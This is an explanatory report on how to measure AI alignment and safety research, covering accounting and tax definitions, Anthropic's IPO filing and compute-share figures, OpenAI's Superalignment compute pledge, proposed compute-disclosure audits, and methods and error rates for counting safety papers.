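The US research tax credit is narrower. To claim it, a company must be experimenting to resolve a technical uncertainty about a new or improved product, process or piece of software. The credit excludes social science and research done abroad, so a study of how people judge an AI system's advice might not qualify. Eligible costs include wages, supplies, rented computing and usually 65 percent of payments to contractors, but not overheads or equipment that loses value over several years.

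Here is how an American company's $37 million of spending on an alignment programme would look under each definition, in millions of dollars:

| Cost | Spent | Financial accounts | US tax credit | Frascati, US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the US | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers in London | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rented cloud computing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Servers that last three years | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
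| Separate project at an outside US laboratory | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Overheads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 29 | 18.6 | 31 |

The Frascati column shows zero for the London researchers because Britain counts them, and zero for the outside laboratory's project because the laboratory reports it. The tax column shows the spending that qualifies for the credit, which is much larger than the credit itself.

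The American survey starts from companies' accounts. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), a company's R&D expense leaves out purchases of long-lived assets but includes their depreciation. Companies report those purchases separately in the survey, so statisticians can get closer to the Frascati figure. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, companies reported $897.5 billion of R&D expense worldwide for 2023. Adjustments removed $65.8 billion, or 7 percent, leaving $831.7 billion of research that the companies had paid for. That is almost $200 billion more than the $635 billion they spent from their own funds on in-house research in the US, because it includes research abroad and at other organisations.

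A 7 percent adjustment is small compared with the disagreements over what counts as alignment, but the adjustment could be much larger for an AI company that buys its own chips. In the example, a third of the spending went on servers, and the accounts show only a third of that server spending in the first year.

### Anthropic's share-offering filing

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the registration statement that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. The statement includes the company's first public audited annual accounts and shows compute costs in some detail.

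Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that it spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025. This was just over half of its operating costs. An amended filing added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, an investor research firm. That was more than it spent in the previous six months combined.

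None of these totals separates research from serving customers, but Gan uses the filing to put a bound on the split. Compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore made up at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent, or $6.5 billion, in the first half of 2026.

"Everything else" includes research and model development, free users, and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be well below 73 percent. Before the filing, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's research compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion. It also estimated the company's compute for serving models at $2.7 billion, based on its profit margin on sales. The research figure is 56 percent of the $7.33 billion in the filing. This is below Gan's 62 percent, as expected if free users and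 internal use made up the rest.

Gan's percentages are also shares of spending, which is a poor guide to chip-hours when prices differ. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, priced well above its long-term contracts. Suppose research and customers each use half of a company's chips, but the customers' half costs twice as much. Research would then account for a third of the spending but half of the computing.

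The accounts will also become harder to compare from year to year. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the cost as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads those costs as a company does with equipment it owns. This change could raise or lower a year's research expense even if the researchers' work stayed the same.

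The filing contains much less information about safety. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's 6 percent estimate for safety came from a separate disclosure, and Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels. If a company doesn't sort its computing by purpose, its finance staff couldn't easily answer a government question about safety either.

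Safety also has costs that no definition of research spending would include. According to Gan, the filing says that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited initial access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace. Delays lose sales, but accounts don't record lost sales as an expense. Some recorded expenses may also pay for research elsewhere. The third-quarter accounts include a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. If any of those donations reach alignment researchers, the research will count towards the work of the organisations that employ them, probably in a later year.

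A prospectus also has a different audience from a safety report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. If so, the filing could understate safety work, while publicity aimed at regulators might overstate it. This is one commentator's reading, but a company has a clear incentive to play down safety spending in a prospectus, since investors may see it as money they won't get back.

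The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, could ask companies for more. Strauss and O'Reilly want it to require common operating figures from AI companies, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report volumes, prices and production costs under common definitions. Their focus is the cost of serving customers, but a breakdown of compute by purpose would be a similar kind of figure. Because the SEC's job is to protect investors, someone would have to argue that investors need to know about safety research. That argument may be easier to make for Anthropic than for most companies, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

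### What Chinese companies did at a tax threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), by Zhao Chen and three co-authors, provides the best evidence on how much companies relabel spending to fit a rewarded category, in this case ordinary R&D.

China taxes most company profits at 25 percent, but companies that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15 percent. To qualify, a company must, among other conditions, spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D. From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

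Reaching the threshold can save a company far more than it costs. For example, a large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million might spend 28 million, or 2.8 percent of sales, on R&D. If it reports 2 million more, it reaches 3 percent and its tax bill falls by about 10 million. If the extra 2 million were really office costs relabeled as research, the company would still save almost as much tax as if it had done the research.

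Chen and his co-authors found in tax records that companies' R&D levels clustered just above 3, 4 and 6 percent, with each size group at its own threshold. If the thresholds had no effect, the number of companies should change smoothly across R&D levels. Since the threshold depends on company size, it is hard to explain the clustering by some natural level of research.

Chinese accounts record R&D as part of administrative expenses, so the researchers looked for relabelling in companies' other administrative costs. Those costs dropped sharply just above the thresholds, as they would if companies had moved some of them into the R&D line. A company that really did more research would have no obvious reason to cut its other administrative costs at the same time.

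The researchers then fitted a model in which each company chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel. It implies that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported R&D. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how costly it is for a company to be caught. Because reported R&D includes some that the companies would have done without the tax cut, the relabelled share of the increase would be higher.

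So the policy produced real research as well as false reports. Chen and his co-authors estimated that doubling a company's real R&D would raise its productivity by 9 percent. In their simulations, a threshold was more effective than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common, so the risk of relabelling alone is not a reason to avoid thresholds.

### A third of AI research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, set the best-known target for safety research when it called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Governments have not adopted this target. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and outside audits but does not specify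 an amount of compute for safety research.

The first argument for the target is that there was so little safety research. Bengio and his co-authors cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, while companies were racing to build systems that might escape human control. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public, so it will tend to do too little. If every company had to meet the same target, none would fall behind by meeting it. A simple fraction is also easy for the public to remember and hold a company to.

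A crude target for safety spending could do a lot of good even if companies relabelled other research as safety to meet it. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its research budget on safety and later reports 33 percent. If half of the reported amount were relabelled, the real share would still have more than tripled, to about 17 percent.

But AI companies could probably relabel much more than Chinese manufacturers did. The company in the earlier example has a $100 million research budget and spends $5 million on alignment by the narrow figure, or $25 million by the broad one. By adding $9 million of existing work on fairness, robustness and misuse to the broad figure, it could report 34 percent and meet the target without changing its research. The report would be truthful, since "safety and ethical use" covers all of this work.

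The company could also reach a third by shrinking the total. If it spends $10 million of a $100 million research budget on safety, the share is only 10%. If it moves $70 million of its other research into a product development budget, the same $10 million becomes a third of the remaining $30 million.

A target would therefore need fixed definitions of both safety and the research budget, and an auditor would have to check both. The narrow figure for alignment is the hardest to inflate, but a third of the budget would then be a very demanding target, since the example company spends 5 percent. A lower target under the narrow definition might produce more alignment research than a third under a loose one.

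Auditors could also look for the signs that Chen and his co-authors found. If reported safety spending jumps in the year a target begins, while spending on product training or security falls by a similar amount, the company has probably moved costs between budgets. To make that comparison, auditors would need several years of accounts from before the target that use the same definitions.

A confidential survey would help check companies' public claims because companies would gain nothing by reporting a high figure in it. If the public claims added up to a third of the companies' research budgets and the survey total came to a tenth, at least one of the two would be wrong. The check would fail if companies copied their public figures into the survey, so the survey would have to collect costs by project aim instead of a single percentage for safety.

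## Measuring the share of computing power

A company's accounts can show how much it spends on compute, but not how it divides that compute among its researchers. This division may be a better sign of the company's priorities than the size of each team, because a large AI company can easily afford a few dozen alignment researchers but has to take the chips they use from other teams.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a headcount can miss limits on a team's computing power. The company set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and it still had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to about six people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter,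 and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests for that too.

Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for how fast AI software improves:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling only labour raises it by 46 percent, and doubling only compute raises it by 37 percent. The formula describes research that makes AI more capable, so the exponents may well differ for alignment.

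Some alignment research uses hardly any compute. A mathematician proving a theorem about when an AI system would resist correction, or a philosopher working on what it means to follow someone's intentions, may need only a laptop. If ten such people work alongside ten experimenters, compute data will show only the experimenters' work.

Anthropic has made a similar point about its own data, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a compute share doesn't directly show its overall commitment to safety. If the average safety researcher used half as much compute as other researchers, a 6 percent share of compute would correspond to about 11 percent of the research staff.

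Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on capabilities compute, but theoretical alignment research uses little compute, so measuring it requires a separate count of people.

### Anthropic's figure for eight days in July

Anthropic's 6 percent is safety's share of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. It excludes the classifiers that screen how people use the company's models, as well as much mixed-purpose work. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that compute which advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Safety's share of the research that AI agents carried out was 12 percent.

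Anthropic calls these figures conservative because of what they leave out. That is reasonable for safety research, but the 6 percent could be too high or too low for alignment research, since safety also includes work on misuse and robustness. If a quarter of the 6 percent went to those topics, and another 10 percent of R&D compute went to mixed-purpose projects with alignment as a secondary aim, the narrow figure for alignment would be 4.5 percent and the broad figure 14.5 percent. Counting 40 percent of the mixed-purpose compute would give 8.5 percent. No one can calculate the actual figures until Anthropic publishes the mixed-purpose share.

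It is less clear how projects that help safety and capabilities unequally are counted. By Soni's account, a project that mostly helped safety and slightly helped capabilities could still count as safety. IT之家 describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering work that promotes both. The difference could matter a lot, because many alignment projects are also somewhat useful for building better models.

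A classifier seems to have applied at least some of Anthropic's best-effort labels. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, outsiders could verify the compute figures only if Anthropic published its category definitions along with the numbers and somebody reran the classifier on a random sample of the data. Rerunning it would show whether the company had reported the results honestly. But if the classifier mistakes some capabilities research for safety research, it will probably repeat the mistake, so people should also read some of the job records.

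Eight days is also a short period for measuring work that comes in bursts. Suppose a company's safety research uses 6 units of compute every week. In a week with a large training run, its other R&D uses 94 units, so safety's share is 6 percent. In a quieter week, the other R&D uses 54 units, and safety's share rises to 10 percent even though safety research hasn't changed. Safety compute can also jump, such as when a team runs a large set of experiments before a release.

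A figure for a whole quarter would smooth out most of these changes and prevent a company from choosing a flattering week. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and says its outside evaluators will see data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That figure covers one team that worked on one problem, and other OpenAI staff also did safety research. Anthropic's figure covers safety research across the company, two or more years later, and its total includes only R&D. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic gives safety three to six times as much priority. Comparing companies would require figures that use the same definitions and the same kind of total.

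### Dean and Larsen's disclosure method

Dean and Larsen have proposed a common method. They designed it to verify that companies are slowing down capabilities research, but it would also produce most of the data needed to measure alignment research. It has six parts:

1. Log every workload. The company records how many chip-hours each job used, on what type of chip, when, and who ran it. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data.
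2. Convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.
3. Classify the workloads as capabilities or non-capabilities, using both AI and people.
4. Estimate idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment that the company hasn't started using.
5. Publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks.
6. Have an outside auditor verify it.

The log has separate entries for R&D, serving customers, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring. It also links related jobs. If an AI agent starts a training run, the records of the run and of the agent's work point to each other. Without those links, an auditor might see an employee's ordinary conversation with a model and miss the research it led to. Some customers have agreements under which the company doesn't keep their data, so the log would have no transcripts for them.

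Converting chips matters because AI companies use several generations of chips from different makers. If hᵢ is the number of hours on chip type i and rᵢ is that chip's power relative to an H100, the total is:

H100-equivalent hours = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + …

Suppose a safety team uses 10,000 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 90,000 hours on newer chips that are 2.5 times as powerful. The safety team has 10 percent of the chip-hours, but only 4.3 percent of the compute:

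10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000 × 2.5) ≈ 4.3%

The same correction could apply to the Superalignment team. If the team could use 2 percent of OpenAI's chips, and each was a third as powerful as the company's other chips, the team had about 0.7 percent of the compute.

The conversion rates are approximate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases them on each chip's peak speed and warns that actual performance may vary. If the newer chips in the example were only twice as fast for the work they did, the safety team's share would be 5.3 percent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates, which would let readers see how much the result depends on them.

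Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Training on human feedback would therefore count as capabilities, and so would an interpretability tool that engineers also used to improve their models. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition isn't very important as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to greatly improve capabilities.

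To show what a disclosure might look like, Dean and Larsen give this hypothetical allocation:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no use in training | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% |

Depending on the total used, the 4 units of non-capabilities R&D are 4 percent of all compute, 4.3 percent of the compute in use, or 5.9 percent of R&D compute. The last share is close to Anthropic's 6 percent, so the example looks realistic for at least one company. Counting the safeguard classifiers would raise the 4 percent to 8 percent, but running them is part of operations, not R&D.

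Non-capabilities R&D is also different from alignment research. It leaves out alignment research that also helps capabilities, and it can include research unrelated to safety. Westover and Sheffield, for example, count some narrow product development as non-capabilities R&D. To measure alignment research, a company would have to split both capabilities and non-capabilities R&D by whether each project aimed to improve alignment.

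Dean and Larsen also show an allocation for a company that is limiting its capabilities research. Serving customers takes 51 percent of compute. Capabilities take 20 percent, down from 66 percent when the customer work that feeds into training is included. If non-capabilities R&D stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of the two research categories would rise from about 6 percent to about 17 percent, even though the company would be doing no more safety research than before. Anyone tracking alignment research through a slowdown would need the number of chip-hours as well as the share.

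### What an audit could establish

Under this proposal, each disclosure would explain how the company and its auditor reached their figures, list any discrepancies they couldn't resolve, and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with projects that use more compute more likely to be selected.

A sample of 30 would be good at finding widespread mislabelling. If a tenth of the non-capabilities compute really went to capabilities research, the chance of selecting at least one such project would be about 96 percent:

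1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. These calculations assume that readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which could be difficult when the company writes the description.

The sample checks for errors in only one direction. That is enough for a limit on capabilities research, because a company has no reason to exaggerate how much it does. But an estimate of alignment research could also be too low, because some of that research may be in the capabilities category. In the hypothetical allocation, if 5 percent of capabilities R&D were really alignment research, that would be another 3.2 percent of all compute, almost as much as the entire non-capabilities category. An auditor measuring alignment research should sample both categories.

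Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could stop a determined company from getting around it. They estimate that extra safeguards in their proposed audit could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat, but the error in a real audit could be higher or lower.

An audit with an error of even 6 percent might work well for limiting capabilities research but be too imprecise to measure a much smaller category, such as alignment research. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a reported 64 percent for capabilities research means the true figure is between 58 and 70 percent, but a reported 4 percent for other research could mean anything from zero to 10 percent. If the error is instead 6 percent of each category's own size, the 4 percent is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

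Misreporting could happen because executives lie or because staff mislead them. Companies could also adjust their work to look good on the measure without anyone telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using compute that isn't in their own logs and classifying capabilities research as something else. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

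Dean and Larsen also want false statements to have consequences. A company could begin by including the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish. Later, the company could include it in its financial disclosures, or a regulator could require it directly. They expect that companies would then check their figures more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

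### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, just before it grew very quickly, though many people would take it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute.

The pledge also didn't make clear how quickly the compute would be used. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The source also described another possibility, in which the team would get 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

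Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its compute every year. The two simpler readings give very different results:

| Year | Company's compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if the team gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

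The team would get 2 percent of all the compute the company used over the four years on the more generous reading, and 0.5 percent on the other. Under the less generous reading, the company could also wait until the fourth year and provide all 20 units at once, which would be 0.7 percent of that year's compute.

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

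By those estimates, the pledged 20 percent was about 20,000 H100s, if OpenAI's compute in July 2023 was similar to its compute at the end of that year. That would have been 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. The actual number would be lower if "secured" covered only chips that OpenAI was already using in July, and higher if it included capacity ordered for later.

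OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise the total by around 25 percent. OpenAI gets some of the revenue from those chips but doesn't control them, so it couldn't have given them to a safety team. A measure of OpenAI's priorities should probably leave them out.

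The evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't honour the pledge while the Superalignment team existed. All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

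Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. But another said the team had problems getting compute from the start. The team completed some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

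It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept the pledge since then. The four years don't end until July 2027, and the company has described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to the Superalignment team. On that reading, safety research anywhere in the company could count towards it. OpenAI has grown so much that it could probably have provided the promised amount since 2024 without much difficulty. Checking whether it did would require a record of the chip-hours used for safety research, converted to a common unit.

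A smaller percentage of a larger total can be more compute. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of those were used for R&D and 6 percent of that half went to safety research, safety research would have used about 30,000 H100s, 50 percent more than the roughly 20,000 that OpenAI pledged. Anthropic's compute has grown a lot since then, so its safety research probably used more than that in July 2026.

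## Finding alignment papers and crediting them to organisations

Anyone can count a company's published papers, but outsiders need its help to measure its compute. Counting alignment papers involves finding them among hundreds of thousands of AI papers, then dividing the credit among the organisations involved. The existing counts are of AI safety papers rather than alignment papers, but two of them include a breakdown by topic, which allows a rough estimate for alignment.

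### Four ways to find papers

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Anyone can repeat the search, but many keywords have several meanings. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that "alignment" can refer to matching up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term, so the results of a keyword search usually need a second check. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched 9,439 papers on generative AI for words such as "safety", "alignment", "testing" and "evaluation". About half the papers matched, but a language model rejected most of those, leaving 1,178.

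Keyword lists also become outdated, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024). The list in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) includes "corrigibility" (an AI system's openness to correction) but not "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). Silva and Oduro found that "jailbreak" was one of the most common terms for harm in safety abstracts from 2020 to 2025.

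Toner and Acharya used keywords only as a starting point. Their main tool was a map of science that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other, so it can find relevant work that uses unusual terms. They narrowed the map down in three steps:

1. They looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent contained a keyword. There were 42.
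2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent papers in each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
3. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

By their estimates, about 12,500 of those papers were on topic. But the largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a subtly altered photo. The clusters closest to alignment were about systems that learn what their objective should be, and much of that research seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda, was outside the eight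 clusters, in one with popular books about the future of AI.

Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. The map had a major update before Toner and Acharya published, and their eight clusters no longer existed in the same form.

A third method is to train a classifier on papers that people have already labelled. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as AI safety or not. The developers then wrote 83 rules for guessing the label, mostly by matching words or dates. They used the rules to roughly label these articles and 15,000 others, and trained a statistical model on those labels. In tests, 73.1 percent of the articles the model flagged were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the safety articles (its recall).

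The people labelling the articles also disagreed with each other. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels matched only 75 percent of the time, so even a program that copied one person perfectly would often disagree with another.

In the newest counts, a language model checks every title and abstract against a written definition. This takes far fewer hand-labelled papers, and anyone who prefers another definition can change the prompt and run it again. Aiken and colleagues tried the method on topics other than safety. Precision was 88 percent and recall 100 percent for papers on developing language models, but recall was only 73 percent for chip design, so good results on one topic don't guarantee good results on safety.

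Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers in two passes. The cheap first pass kept any paper that might be about safety, 3,172 in all, because the second pass could remove a wrongly kept paper but not recover a lost one. The second pass used a much longer prompt to judge how central safety was to each paper, and confirmed 2,182. The conference count that put safety at 8.3 percent of papers for 2026 also used a language model, but sorted the papers in a single pass.

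### Why the shares differ

These methods have produced shares from under 1 percent to over 8 percent:

| Count | Method | What counts as safety | Papers searched | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | Robustness, interpretability, learning objectives from people | 1.9 million in AI clusters | Up to 2021 | Under 1% |
| ETO | Trained classifier | Broad, including bias | AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | 2% |
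| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model | Broad, including robustness | 102,329 at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8% to 3.4% |
| Conference count | Language model | Misalignment and other risks from highly capable AI | 55,794 at 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Language model, two stages | Almost the same as the conference count | 69,290 at 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 |

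Much of the gap arises because the two datasets cover different years. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety rose from 1.5 percent of papers in 2023 to 4 percent in 2024, a year that ETO's data doesn't cover. For 2020, Silva and Oduro found only 0.5 percent, well below ETO's 2 percent, as one would expect from their narrower definition. ETO's figure is now too old to quote as the current share.

Two counts can also reach similar totals while including different papers. Silva and Oduro's overall share is close to Roytburg and Miller's, and the two studies cover some of the same conferences. But when Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets, they classed only 27 percent of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety category as safety under their own definition. They classed another 31 percent as research on reliability or explanation, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics.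 Some of the general papers used safety terms in another sense. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either count has found the right papers.

The conference count and Silva and Oduro's seem to match better, since both show safety's share growing from almost nothing to more than 6 percent. But they aren't independent. Both were made using DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes of papers, so they probably share many errors.

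It would also be risky to treat the rise from 6.4 percent in 2025 to 8.3 percent in 2026 as a year's growth, because the 2026 conference count has no equivalent of Silva and Oduro's second stage. That stage lowered their share by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, and without it their 2025 figure would have been about 8 percent.

Both counts sort their safety papers by topic. The topics closest to alignment are interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check), monitoring, deception, control, deliberately misaligned test models and the theory of agents. These make up 1,406 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, or 60 percent, and 62 percent of those in Silva and Oduro's count. If the same proportion held in 2026, alignment would be about 5 percent of the papers at those conferences. This figure is rough because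 interpretability is the largest topic in both counts, and some of that research doesn't concern a system's aims.

A count can also change because the database behind it changed. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO stopped using a commercial source in 2025 and lost about 7 percent of the publications in its database. The loss was fairly even across fields and regions, so it should have affected totals more than shares. The same update corrected errors in authors' affiliations, which lowered some countries' and organisations' counts. Anyone comparing two years should take both figures from the same version of the database.

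ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be significantly incomplete because publications take time to reach its sources. Conference proceedings have less of this lag, but the share of accepted papers that are about safety depends on reviewers as well as researchers. If reviewers come to like safety papers more, that share will rise even if researchers submit the same mix as before.

### How errors distort a small share

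Classifier errors matter more when the category is rare. Sensitivity is the share of safety papers that a classifier finds, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of other papers that it correctly rejects. The share it reports is a mixture of correct finds and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

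true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.98. Correcting for them lowers an observed share of 8.3 percent slightly, to 7.6 percent, but it lowers an observed share of 2.5 percent to 0.6 percent.

For example, suppose 60 of 10,000 papers are about safety. The classifier finds 51 of them, but it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,940, which is 199 papers. It therefore flags 250 papers, or 2.5 percent of the total, and about four out of five of those are mistakes.

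False alarms can also hide growth. If the observed share of safety research rises from 2.5 to 8.3 percent, the share seems to have slightly more than tripled, but with these error rates the true share has grown more than twelvefold.

A specificity of 0.98 is too pessimistic for the conference count, at least for the early years. Its classifier flagged only 0.3 percent of papers in 2019, so its specificity that year was at least 0.997, even if every flagged paper was a false positive. If the specificity was the same in 2026 and the sensitivity was 0.85, the true share for 2026 would be 9.4 percent, higher than the observed 8.3 percent.

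Classifying papers has probably become harder since then. Few papers in 2019 used the vocabulary of AI safety, but many ordinary papers on language models now mention alignment or red-teaming. The classifier's specificity may therefore have fallen, and the 2026 figure could be too high or too low.

The same calculation shows how uncertain ETO's 2 percent is. With a sensitivity of 0.798, the true share would be 1.9 percent if the specificity were 0.995, but 1.3 percent if it were 0.99. The published precision of 73.1 percent doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because precision falls as a category becomes rarer, and safety papers are probably rarer in AI research as a whole than among the articles ETO labelled. Some of those articles came from conferences and workshops relevant to safety.

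People would have to read random samples of both the flagged and the rejected papers to estimate both error rates. If just 1 percent of the 53,466 rejected papers in the conference count were really about safety, they would add 535 papers, or 23 percent, to the total. A random sample of 1,000 rejected papers would contain about ten of these, but could easily contain five or fifteen by chance.

Silva and Oduro used a cheaper check. They ran a second language model from a different family on a sample of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep and 85 percent of the second-stage ones. Since most papers passed the second stage, the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46 for the second stage, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then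 read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed at that stage and sided with the main model on 29.

That result is encouraging, but the check can't detect papers that both models got wrong. It therefore doesn't provide the sensitivity and specificity that the formula needs.

### Whole, fractional and lead counting

Most AI papers have several authors, often from different organisations. Whole counting gives every organisation full credit for a paper. Fractional counting divides one unit of credit among the authors. Lead counting gives all the credit to the organisation that led the work.

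Suppose a company writes one paper alone and supplies two of the four authors on a second and one of the ten on a third. Universities lead both joint papers. The company has three papers by whole counting, 1.6 by fractional counting (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) and one by lead counting.

The choice makes a large difference for AI companies. In the conference count, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers by any affiliation, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51, but only 42 as the lead. MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do safety research under experienced mentors, is the lead on the most papers, with 48. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, is the lead on 46.

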